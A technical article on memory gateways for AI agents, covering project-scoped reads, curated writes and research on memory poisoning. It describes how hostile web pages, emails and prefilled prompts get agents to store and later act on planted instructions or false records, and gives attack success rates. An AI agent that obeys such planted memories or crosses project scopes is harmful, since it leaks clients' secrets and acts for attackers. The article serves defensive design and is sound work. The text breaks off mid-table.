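# Memory gateways for AI agents: project scope on reads and curation of writes

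## What agent memory is and what a gateway controls

A memory gateway is a service that handles every request to read or write an AI agent's long-term memory. It controls what the agent may see and what may be saved. An AI agent here is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a terminal or a web browser and reading their results before it picks the next step. Long-term memory is text or data stored outside the model and reused in later sessions. A gateway is worth having because an agent that works on several projects can carry one project's secrets into another, and an agent that saves what it reads can save something false or hostile and act on it weeks later.

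Switching memory off would remove both risks, but a language model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that rereads the same documentation every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. It also cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on earlier sessions, where completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a model with only a long prompt replaced an agent with active memory.

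Agent memory takes several forms. According to AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current systems, the coding agent Claude Code and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw keep durable context in files, while the libraries Mem0 and LangMem extract information that can persist across sessions. Du finds that most production agents combine the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) with an external store, which they search for a few records at each step.

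### One cycle, from session to prompt

Suppose a firm's coding agent works for two clients, on projects called Alder and Birch, and keeps the memories of both in one shared store. On Birch, the agent spends an afternoon on a build that keeps failing while it downloads packages. The session produces a raw trace, the unedited log of its messages, tool calls, tool outputs and errors. The log contains an access key that a command printed, two fixes that failed and one that worked. It also contains an instruction to install packages from an unknown server, which came from a web page the agent opened while looking for help.

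Systems differ in what they do with the trace next. The crudest method is to cut the text into chunks and save them all. The simplest baseline in *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose memory several people share, works this way. Mem0, also included in the benchmark, picks out the important facts and then adds, updates or deletes entries.

The word "memory" therefore covers different things. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) contrasts episodic memory, which means stored records of particular past events, with semantic memory (general facts) and procedural memory (reusable ways of doing something). These categories describe what a record is about, not how clean it is, so a chunk of the Birch log and a two-line note on the afternoon's failure are both episodic. A curated record is a short, self-contained memory that a person or program has written from a trace,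 checked, and labelled with its source and permitted uses. For Birch, it might give the error, the fix that worked, and the project and session it came from. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) similarly distinguishes archive-only memory, such as raw logs and unreviewed notes, from summarised, filtered memory that may enter a prompt.

Later, a session needs something from the store. An encoder, a model that maps text to numbers, turns the agent's query into an embedding: a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that represents the meaning of the text. The system has already done the same for every record. Texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

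similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Here q is the embedding of the query and m is the embedding of a record. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The search returns the k records with the highest scores, where k is a small number such as five. In a large store, the search uses an index to find these records approximately, without comparing the query with every record.

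The user's words often make a poor query. Du gives the example of "Why did that crash?", which should retrieve a crash log from two sessions ago, even though the log may look nothing like the question. Some systems therefore have a language model rewrite the query first, or add the agent's current subgoal to it.

Finally, the records enter the prompt. *MemGuard* (2026), a system for governing agent memory, puts them in a compact block before the task, with up to five records of useful procedures, two summaries and two warnings drawn from past failures. The block opens with an instruction not to treat memory as ground truth and not to follow it when the current observation contradicts it. This instruction is sensible, but the model may not comply.

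Du condenses the whole cycle into two functions:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

At step t, the agent receives an input x_t, such as a user's message, a sensor reading or the result of a tool call. M_t is the memory at that step, and the read function R takes the memory and the input and returns the records to give the model. The agent's active goals are g_t. The policy π, in practice a prompted or partly fine-tuned language model, turns the input, records and goals into an action a_t. In the second line, the write function U takes the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback o_t from the environment and any reward-like signal r_t, and returns M_{t+1}, the memory for the next step.

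In a well-designed system, U appends new entries, summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. The two functions also affect each other, because the agent's actions shape what U writes, which in turn shapes later actions. This is why Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

As written, R takes two arguments, the memory and the input, but not the identity of whoever is asking. Du's formula is a general description, not a security design, and the survey separately lists per-user access scoping among the things a deployment must provide. But many simple memory systems do leave out the requester's identity.

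### What similarity search leaves unchecked

Two weeks after the Birch session, an Alder build fails in the same way. The agent searches the store, and the closest matches are chunks of the Birch log, because they describe the same error in similar words. One chunk contains Birch's access key, and another contains the sentence about the unknown server.

The key appearing in an Alder session is an example of leakage, which means returning a memory to a caller outside its scope (the callers and tasks that may use it). The web page's sentence is an example of memory poisoning, which means planting false or hostile content in memory to influence later sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces both problems to persistence. Private memory can leak across users or sessions when nothing enforces scope, and a poisoned record can take effect long after the attacker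 has gone. Filtering the current prompt fixes neither problem, because the harm is already in the store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the delay defeats any check limited to a single turn, because no such check covers both the planting and the later use. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks in several ways.

In the Alder session, the search worked as designed. The cosine formula compares a query with a record and has no term for permission. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) makes the same point: a similarity score measures how relevant a document is and carries no information about who has permission to read it. If documents under different policies have similar meanings, the search will return them together unless something else separates them. A better encoder would, if anything, make the problem slightly worse,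 because it would find the Birch key more reliably.

The formula does not account for truth either. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a store that holds two facts about the same service, one giving its port as 8000 and a later one giving 8080. Both match a question about the port almost perfectly. The paper also found that contradictions were on average more similar to the original statement than rewordings were, because changing one value is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding that differed by two words and agreed in meaning had a similarity score of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

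*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) cautions against concluding that embeddings cannot represent negation at all, because part of the effect comes from how people test it. Reversals usually keep most of the original words, with a mean overlap of about 0.715 on a scale from 0 to 1, while faithful restatements replace nearly all of them and overlap by about 0.062. A test that compares the two therefore largely measures shared wording. The practical problem remains for a memory store, though, because those overlap figures come from naturally written inputs. The two failed Birch fixes, for example, probably share most of their words with the fix that worked.

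An outdated record can mislead a model even when the model also has the correct one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave a model four statements that included the correct one, then replaced an unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the correct one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Both are open models well behind today's strongest, and the newer one lost far less accuracy, so the effect may be smaller in a frontier model.

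*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found the same weakness in a different way, using 892 real facts that changed over time. Two memory policies, one that discarded some records and one that kept everything, returned the same top statement for every test query. Yet when no dates were shown, the accuracy of the answers differed by 29.5 points for one reading model and 65.6 for another. The difference probably came from the lower-ranked results, which suggests that excluding bad records matters as much as retrieving the right one.

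### Where the gateway stands and what it must do

The store often lacks the information it would need to fix this itself. AWS's *Access AgentCore Memory through a gateway*, the documentation for a commercial memory service, explains that when a firm's backend calls the service on behalf of many users, the service receives only the backend's credentials and cannot verify which user a request is for. The application's code has to attach the correct user and namespace (a labelled partition of the store) to each request, and a mistake in that code can expose one user's data to another.

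Writes have a similar gap. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent, its users, other agents and the organisation that publishes rules for all of them all write to memory. A database can store everything they write, but it does not by itself determine whose records take precedence, who must approve a record or who may see it.

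A gateway makes these decisions. On each read, it identifies the caller and project, and returns only records whose scope covers that caller and task. It should also withhold records that have expired or are not yet approved, and label each record it returns with its source. In Du's formula, this adds the caller as an argument to R.

When an agent proposes a write, the gateway treats it as a candidate. It records the source, assigns a scope, and checks for secrets and conflicts with existing records before deciding what to do with the candidate. It sends some candidates to a person. Jayaram and colleagues list the possible outcomes as add, update, merge, supersede, quarantine or reject. A quarantined candidate stays available for inspection but can't be retrieved.

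The access key in the Birch trace should not enter retrievable memory at all, even for Birch, and the sentence about the unknown server should be quarantined or deleted. The working fix can become a curated record scoped to Birch. The failed fixes are wrong as advice, but they could save the next session an hour if the record says plainly that they failed. Alder's build has the same fault, so the Birch fix would help there, and a rule against all sharing would prevent that. Yet the fix may also reveal how another client's systems work, a risk the similarity score does not measure, so someone with the authority to decide has to widen the scope deliberately.

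"Memory gateway" is not yet a settled term. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an agent operating system, uses it for the layer that requires explicit authorization whenever one agent reads another's memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes "governance middleware", with one gate that filters reads by identity and freshness and another that refuses writes contradicting a set of protected facts. Jayaram and colleagues use "memory middleware" for a layer they want to extract lessons from traces as well as police them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses "governed memory" and requires every retrieval to satisfy the policies of a record's scope as well as a similarity match. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) extends the phrase to "governed memory operating system".

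The designs behind these names differ widely in maturity. The framework of Lam and colleagues is conceptual, with hypotheses for others to test, and Jayaram and colleagues call their paper a preliminary report. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* enforces its full set of controls on its main write path but has yet to extend them to other entry points. AWS offers a commercial version. Its announcement of 28 August, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026), describes isolation by user and by tenant (a customer or organisation that shares infrastructure with others). The gateway authenticates the caller, identifies the requested memory operation, and forwards the request only if the firm's policies allow it. It does not check whether a record is true. The fine-grained policies also do not cover operations that create, update or delete records in batches because, AWS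 explains, one such request carries many records and the policy engine cannot evaluate them individually.

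## How hostile or false content enters memory

An agent can save hostile text to its own memory without anyone breaking into the store. It reads web pages, emails, files and tool outputs as it works, and some of that material ends up in its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's memory writes into four channels, which differ in what triggers the write and in who or what determines the saved text.

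### The four write channels

In an explicit instruction write, the agent saves something because text it reads contains an instruction to remember it. This is how the memory feature is meant to work when the user types the instruction. But a language model receives all its input as one continuous sequence, with no structural boundary between commands and material to read, so it can mistake an instruction in a web page for one from its user. Whoever wrote the text controls the content of the memory, leaving almost nothing for the model to decide. On the Birch project, this would happen if the web page contained an instruction to remember the unknown server.

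Under a standing write policy, the agent saves content without a request. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions for every session, tells the agent to save whatever is relevant or important, and the model judges what it reads by that rule. Dash and colleagues found criteria this vague in OpenClaw. An outsider controls the content, but the model decides whether to save it and how to word it. If the web page stated as fact that Birch's packages now come from a new server, the agent might well save it, because a coding agent ought to remember where a project gets its packages.

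In compaction, the agent condenses its history into a summary and stores it. The software triggers this when the context window fills up or a session ends, but the model selects what to keep. By then, the context mixes user messages, tool outputs and web text, and compaction prompts typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. The model also tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. An outsider who supplies much of the text can therefore influence what the summary keeps. That text also counts towards the context limit, so the outsider can influence when the agent writes the summary.

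The last channel turns a finished task into a skill, a saved set of steps for the agent to reuse. The model decides whether the task is worth keeping and what the steps were, but an outsider may have influenced some of them. If the agent had installed packages from the unknown server and the Birch build had then passed, the skill would include that server. This is worse than a false fact because the agent carries out a skill directly. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat any run without an error as confirmation, so a bad step can become more entrenched over time.

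False content can enter through any of these channels without an attacker. A summary of the Birch session that left out the word "failed" would turn a broken fix into advice, and a gateway that checked only for malicious content would let it through. Most research on these channels covers deliberate attacks, so it gives little idea of how often agents store false content by mistake.

### How often poisoning succeeds

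Dash and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei Canada, built a benchmark called MPBench to measure the attacks. Each of its 3,240 test cases places one hostile instruction or false statement in material that an agent handles during an ordinary task, such as reading a file or an email. The team tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with default settings and the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B.

The test has two stages. After the task, a separate language model checks whether the store contains the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it. The share of cases where it does is the attack success rate (ASR). A new session then makes a related request, and a judge checks whether the planted memory affects the agent's answer or actions. This retrieval success rate (RSR) counts only cases where the first stage succeeded, so the chance that an attempt changes a later session is:

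overall success = ASR × RSR

| Attack class | Write channel | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | HERMES ASR | HERMES RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Explicit instruction | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for an ordinary user reply | Explicit instruction | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
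| False fact | Standing write policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | Standing write policy | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Bad step in a skill | Finished task to skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The overall success rate for the command that waits for a user's reply is about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES. Because both agents used the same model, the difference must come mainly from the software around it. HERMES saves information more readily and compacts its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. A poisoned record in HERMES is therefore in the model's context whether or not the task calls for it.

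Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are proportionally easier to poison. It is plausible that such agents are easier to poison, but testing two agents can't show that the relationship is proportional, and a different model might give different rates. The email, Slack and web tests were also artificial, because the researchers pasted the hostile text beside the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data. A real agent would often get no such warning, so these tests may understate the risk.

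Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a model's input take over its current task, to see whether they could also detect memory poisoning. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, did best, detecting 67.67% of poisoning attempts and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard detected 38.33% of attempts and rarely flagged harmless inputs. CommandSans detected 52.33% but also flagged 45% of harmless inputs, and DataFilter flagged 23% of hostile inputs and 53.33% of harmless ones.

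Training or adapting the filters for memory poisoning raised PIGuard's detection rate to only 47.67% and lowered PromptArmor's to 61.6%. The filters had the most trouble with attacks that contain no command. In its original form, PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures.

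The abstract's claim that existing defences "fail to cover" memory poisoning is stronger than the paper's results support. A filter that stops two-thirds of attacks with few false alarms is worth having, but it can't be the only barrier, because one successful write can affect many later sessions. Other attacks target the steps after the input filter. *MemPoison* (2026) describes one designed to survive the extraction and rewriting that some systems perform before storing anything.

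### Three kinds of attacker

The most powerful attacker can edit the memory store directly. *AgentPoison*, an attack published in 2024, plants malicious records in an agent's memory or knowledge base and uses chosen triggers to make the agent retrieve them. Someone with this access is either an insider or has already broken in. A gateway can do little against an attacker who can bypass it, so the store needs its own access controls.

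*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) examines whether an ordinary user could poison an agent's memory just by sending queries, since attackers often have no direct access to it. Its attack, MINJA, induces the agent to generate malicious records and save them itself. The agent later retrieves those records as examples when it answers someone else. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives MINJA's success rates as over 95% for injection and over 70% for the attack on most datasets, under idealised conditions with little else in memory.

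MINJA harms other people only if they share a memory with the attacker. If a gateway returned each user's records to that user alone, the attacker would mostly poison their own sessions. But this would also block useful sharing, such as passing the Birch fix to Alder.

An attacker who controls only a web page or document does not need to contact the agent. MPBench covers only this attacker, and *MemoryDojo* (2026), another benchmark, similarly lets the attacker alter a tool's output but not the user's requests or the memory system. This attacker has the least access, but the attack may be harder for a gateway to recognise. The agent reads the page during a legitimate user's session, so the proposed write arrives with valid credentials and the correct project, and it will pass a check on the caller's scope. Scope still limits the damage, since a false record that enters through Birch's work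 should stay in Birch. To keep the record out of Birch's memory, the gateway has to examine the record itself.

Commercial assistants are vulnerable to this too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used outside content to make assistants store fabricated memories about their users. The attack succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through their deployed interfaces. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), from researchers at New Mexico State University, presents a similar attack called GhostWriter. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory*, the agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time.

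### Testing MINJA against a memory already in use

Sunil and colleagues tested whether MINJA still works once an agent has accumulated legitimate memories. Their agent answers questions about electronic health records by writing code to query a database, and all the clinical staff share one memory. The attack tries to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asks about another. They tried 50 versions of the attack on one pair of patients, with a question about length of stay in intensive care.

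This agent chooses memories by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, so it compares spelling rather than meaning. The researchers varied the records already in memory, the number of attack queries, and the number of records the agent retrieved.

With an initially empty memory, two attack queries and three retrieved records, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding six legitimate memories reduced the success rate to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. These memories were four general health queries and two correct answers to other questions about the targeted patient.

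The wording of the records explains much of the drop. The clinician's question names only the targeted patient, while the malicious records name two patients. Legitimate records about the targeted patient are therefore closer to the question and take up the few available places. Doubling the number of attack queries from two to four made no significant difference for the same reason. Retrieving more records did, because it left room for the malicious ones:

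| Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Sunil and colleagues argue that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital system, which might hold millions of records. This is plausible for a patient with a long history in the agent's memory. But the total number of records matters less than how many closely match the question. A new patient or a project in its first week has few close matches, so both are closer to the empty-memory test. An attacker might also adapt the wording to compete with the existing records, which the experiment didn't test.

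The figures are rough, so the large fall in attack success is more informative than any exact rate. Some figures, such as 6.67%, can't come from 50 runs, so the number of trials is unclear. The paper's injection rate also seems to mean different things for the two models. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell to 26.67% after the six memories were added, which the paper attributes to fewer malicious records reaching the prompt. For Llama, it stayed near 100%, which the paper takes to mean that the memory accepted the records even though they rarely changed the answer.

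The researchers also tested a defence based on trust scores. A guard model screened the agent's inputs and outputs. Each candidate memory that got through was scored from 0 to 1 on whether the code looked safe, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether the answer matched the correct one in the dataset. The system would store only candidates with high enough scores. It would also reduce the scores of old memories over time and exclude any below a threshold at retrieval.

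This system was tested on 101 malicious queries with each of two models, using the same model as agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidates reached the scoring stage. None scored above 0.4, and the system rejected them all, including harmless ones, so no malicious or useful content entered memory.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system failed in the opposite way, accepting 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them malicious. Every accepted candidate scored a perfect 1.0, so a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them, and no threshold could have separated the malicious memories from the 28 harmless ones. Sunil and colleagues call the result a "confidence filter" rather than a "security filter". The system failed even though it could check answers against the dataset, which a gateway in a hospital could not do. Using one model as both agent and guard probably didn't help, since whatever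 misled the agent could also mislead the guard.

### Why the harm can appear weeks later

A planted memory usually has no effect until the agent retrieves it, which depends on what someone asks next. *Hidden in Memory* measured this in tests where the agent had to take actions. The agent retrieved the false memory 94–98% of the time when a later request was close to the attacker's goal, and 13–18% of the time when the request was on a distant topic. Once retrieved for a related task, the memory affected behaviour in 60% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1. A poisoned agent can therefore do a lot of unrelated work normally.

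*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the delay with a hypothetical helpdesk. A customer submits a refund request with an attached document that contains a hidden instruction. The agent saves the instruction as part of its summary and replies normally. Six weeks later, another session retrieves the summary and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Someone reviewing only one of the sessions would not detect the attack.

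Gao and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *MemPoison*, found that checks made when records are written to memory admit records that look harmless individually and become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or meets a particular trigger.

A computer scientist at the University of Regina, working with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary, studied how such attacks develop over 2,614 simulated trajectories, or sequences of agent steps. Their article, which Stuff republished from The Conversation, describes four types of attack, namely chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor attacks could escape tests that checked each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. An agent's behaviour could also become more suspicious, then less so, before the attack took effect.

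The article gives no success rates and doesn't name the models, so it can't show how common these patterns are. It does show a weakness in a common kind of security test. If an agent reads a hostile page and then behaves normally, the attack may have failed, or the page's content may be in memory, where a later relevant request could retrieve it. A tester has to inspect the store and follow the agent through later sessions to know which.

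The security company Forcepoint points out that an attacker who can poison an agent's memory does not need stolen credentials, a software flaw or access to the model. Cisco's MemoryTrap demonstration targeted Claude Code's memory, and Anthropic has since fixed the weakness.

### Attempts outside research

Microsoft (2026) found evidence that companies have tried to manipulate assistants' memories to promote themselves. It examined links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or in emails. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

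Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and freely available tools made the buttons easy to add. The consequences could still be serious if, for example, an assistant kept favouring one company's financial or medical advice. Microsoft also notes that some of these websites carry comments and forum posts, so an assistant that treats the site as reliable might treat strangers' posts there as reliable too.

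Microsoft counted attempts, not memories that assistants had stored, so its figures show that companies are trying the technique but not how often it works. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

These buttons use the explicit instruction channel in a way that MPBench doesn't test. Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker can't send messages as the user, but here the user's own click submits the request. A gateway that trusted users more than web pages would trust this request as the user's, even though the user may never have read it. To catch it, the gateway would need to detect that the text came from a link, or ask the user to confirm the memory before saving it.

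Evidence of more hostile use is thinner. Dash and colleagues list real-world incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but their sources for the Azure and Bedrock incidents are security researchers, at Microsoft and at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 respectively. Still, victims could easily miss an attack that takes effect weeks later, so the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

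## Defining a project's scope and identifying the caller

To decide whether to refuse a read, a gateway must identify the caller and check the record's labels, which specify which callers may use it. The caller's identity has to come from outside the model, because the model's output may be wrong or may repeat an instruction it has just read.

### Nested scopes

Scopes are usually nested. In the Birch example, an agent works on a project, a team runs that project, and the team belongs to the firm, which is one tenant of the company that hosts its memory. Jayaram and colleagues also list individual users, code repositories and single tasks as possible scopes. They would by default limit each search to the scope the agent is working in.

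A record can carry one field for each level. The working Birch fix might have the firm's name in its tenant field, "build" in its team field and "birch" in its project field, with the agent field left empty because any agent on Birch may use it. A simple rule could then decide each read:

allow(c, m) if c[f] = m[f] for every field f that m fills in

Here c is the caller and m is the record. A record with only the tenant field filled in is open to the whole firm, which is convenient for general advice. But a label missing by mistake also widens access. If an import script dropped the team and project fields from Birch's records, Alder's agents could read them all. The gateway is safer if it rejects records with empty fields and requires an explicit value, such as "any", wherever access should be wide.

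Nesting also creates conflicts, because an agent on Birch can read both Birch's records and the firm's. The narrower record should probably take precedence for a coding convention, but it should not for a security rule, because a poisoned Birch record about an unknown package server could otherwise override the firm's ban on such servers. GitLab's *Memory and context injection*, a design page for its coding agents, lists project, group, instance and organisation as scopes but leaves open how to rank them. GitLab marks the design "Not for now".

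### Why the model should not name the project

Suppose the agent's search tool takes two arguments, a query and a project name, and the model fills in both. While working on Alder's build, the agent opens a comment that recommends searching for the same error under "birch", and the model does so. The gateway checks that each record's project field matches the argument, then returns details of another client's systems. The check worked as written, but it compared the records with a value the caller had chosen.

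This can happen without an attacker. A developer might paste in an error message that mentions Birch, or Alder's code might contain a folder with that name, and the model might guess the wrong project. Writes are vulnerable too, because a hostile page that the agent reads during Birch's work could make it save a false record under "alder". Scope would then no longer confine the damage to Birch.

A naming convention in the prompt is weaker still. The prompt might tell the model to use only records whose names begin with "alder/", but the search would still return Birch's records. Even if the model ignored them, their text would already be in an Alder session.

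One improvement is to remove the project from the tool's arguments. LangChain's *How to configure dynamic namespaces*, a guide to the LangMem library, shows a namespace template with a blank for the user's ID, which the application's runtime configuration fills in. The agent can use its memory without needing the records' location, and the model can't choose the namespace. However, the store still relies on the application to fill in the right one.

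A credential that the server can verify closes this gap. When a user or agent signs in, an identity provider issues a signed token containing statements about them, called claims. Changing a claim invalidates the signature. AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* describes memory gateway policies that use these claims. A policy can require the actor ID in a request (AWS's label for whose memory it is) to equal the token's "sub" claim, which identifies the signed-in user or agent. A policy that forbids a request overrides one that permits it. If the model supplies the wrong ID, the gateway refuses the request.

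The token has to identify the project as well as the user. A developer who works on both Alder and Birch has the same "sub" claim in both sessions, so a policy that checked only the user would let memories from one project into the other. AWS describes a policy for users that compares the path in the request with the full namespace path in the caller's token. The firm could do the same for projects by issuing a new token for each session. It would also need to keep Birch's token off the machine that runs Alder's agent, since an agent with a terminal may be able to read any credential stored there.

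Writes need the same protection. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (2026) announces that developers can define up to five custom variables, such as tenant or team. The application supplies the values when it sends in a conversation, and the service inserts them into the namespace when it extracts long-term memories, so a memory's scope is set before the memory exists. One wrong value could put everything extracted from a session in the wrong project, and a policy that covered only searches would not prevent it.

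Such policies can be awkward to adopt because firms often label memories with internal user IDs that don't match the IDs in their login tokens. Firms can add the internal ID to the token, isolate by namespace instead, or change the IDs on new records and tolerate a mixture of old and new IDs for a while. AWS recommends testing the policies in a log-only mode, which records the requests they would have refused but doesn't block them. The policies don't isolate memories until the firm turns on enforcement.

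The same problem arises when agents delegate to other agents. Zou and colleagues observe that agents now identify themselves with self-declared strings, so an agent that receives a task can't verify who authorised it. Under their AgentKernel proposal, the system would enrol each agent cryptographically and pass permissions along a chain it can check. In the example, a helper that Alder's agent starts should get Alder's scope or a narrower one. Zou and colleagues also criticise governance software that runs in the same process as the agent it governs. This is a good argument for running a memory gateway as a separate service, since an agent that can run commands might tamper with a library in its own process. Even a separate server has to apply the verified identity when it searches, because identifying the caller correctly doesn't by itself limit what a search returns.

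### Three ways to lay out the store

The firm could give Alder and Birch separate stores. A search of Alder's store then can't return a Birch record, however similar the text, because the store doesn't contain any. In Anthropic's developer reference, *Memories*, programs access each memory through the ID of the store that holds it. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* describes an experimental option that goes further by keeping a repository's memories in a file inside the repository, though this option doesn't support memories that belong to a user. The gateway still has to choose the store from the caller's credential, because choosing the wrong store exposes everything in it.

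Separate stores cost more to run, since the firm must create, secure and back up each one. Closing a project is easy, though, because the firm can delete the whole store. Sharing is harder. If the firm copies the Birch fix into Alder's store, a later correction to the original won't reach the copy. A third store for approved lessons, readable from both projects, avoids this but requires a second search.

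Namespaces put all the records in one store and give each a path, such as /clients/birch/. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* says developers can set the path as narrowly as one session or as widely as the entire store. Access rules can then cover an exact namespace or everything under a path. Adding a project takes almost no work, but the isolation depends on every request carrying the right path and on the system matching it correctly. AWS tells developers to end paths with a slash because a rule for paths beginning /clients/birch would also match /clients/birchwood.

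A lesson for both projects can go one level up, at /clients/, but every other client's project can then read it too. A tree has no natural place for a record that Alder and Birch may use but a third client may not. Google's Memory Bank, which stores agents' memories, uses a set of labels instead of a path. Google Cloud's *Fetch memories* specifies that a search considers only memories with the same scope as the request, so an agent that needed both Birch's records and the firm's would have to search twice.

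In the third layout, a policy compares the labels on each record with the attributes of the caller. A record can list Alder and Birch as its permitted projects. Someone can later withdraw Alder's access by editing that list, and if the fix turns out to be wrong, they only have to correct one record. This is the best of the three layouts for selective sharing, provided the labels can change. Google's *Agent Platform API . reasoningEngines . memories* makes a memory's scope permanent, so widening it means creating another memory.

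The main difficulty with attribute rules is getting them right. One faulty rule can expose every project in the store, and AWS warns that a policy may pass validation but refuse legitimate requests because it refers to a field they don't contain. An ordinary search filter is also easy to mistake for an access rule. AWS offers filters by department, priority or date on top of namespaces to make results more relevant, but a filter can't restrict access if the application can leave it out.

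A firm can combine the layouts. Alder and Birch are clients who would object to any mixing of their data, so separate stores seem right for them. A small shared store could hold approved lessons. Attribute rules could separate teams within Birch, where a mistake would matter less. If both projects were the firm's own products, one store with careful rules might be enough.

### Private by default, shared on purpose

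Jayaram and colleagues propose that memories start private and that people publish them deliberately, mainly because wrongly sharing a memory is worse than wrongly withholding it. Someone loses an hour if the Birch fix stays private when Alder could have used it, but if Birch's confidential details reach Alder, anyone who read them will still know them after the record is deleted.

They also want isolation to apply to every operation on the store, including deletion, audits and the consolidation of similar records. Consolidation is easy to overlook. Alder and Birch had the same build failure, so a background job that merges similar memories might combine their records. A search could then check the merged record's scope correctly and still return details from both clients.

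A memory can also be too private. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that learns from a failure never to copy one service's staging configuration to production. If the lesson stays in one developer's tool, teammates' agents can repeat the failure. The team can't correct the lesson, and it disappears when the developer changes tools.

GitHub (2026) reports some evidence from wider use. Its Copilot agents share memories within a repository, so the agent writing code can follow a convention that the agent reviewing code has learned. In tests with real developers, 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes to the code) were merged when it had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the reviewing agent's comments rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub was testing its own product, and it compared memory with no memory, so the figures don't show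 how much of the gain came from sharing. They also don't cover sharing between repositories, which the system doesn't allow.

A sensible default scope is therefore one project, with narrower scopes for personal matters and a deliberate decision before anything leaves the project. People already share code and documents in roughly this way. Deliberate sharing takes effort, however, and if it takes too much, most useful lessons will stay in the project where they were learned.

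### Where current products draw the boundary

Existing products define a project's boundary differently. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describe assistants whose makers run the memory themselves, as GitHub does for Copilot. AWS and Google sell memory as a component and leave the firm that builds the agent to define more of the boundary.

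| Product | Unit of isolation | Default | Who can cross the boundary | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT projects | Project, if set to project-only memory | Private projects use account memory; shared projects are project-only | The user, by changing a private project's setting | OpenAI |
| Claude projects | Project | Project and account memory are both available in the project, and chats outside it can use its memory | The user, through an account-memory setting | Anthropic |
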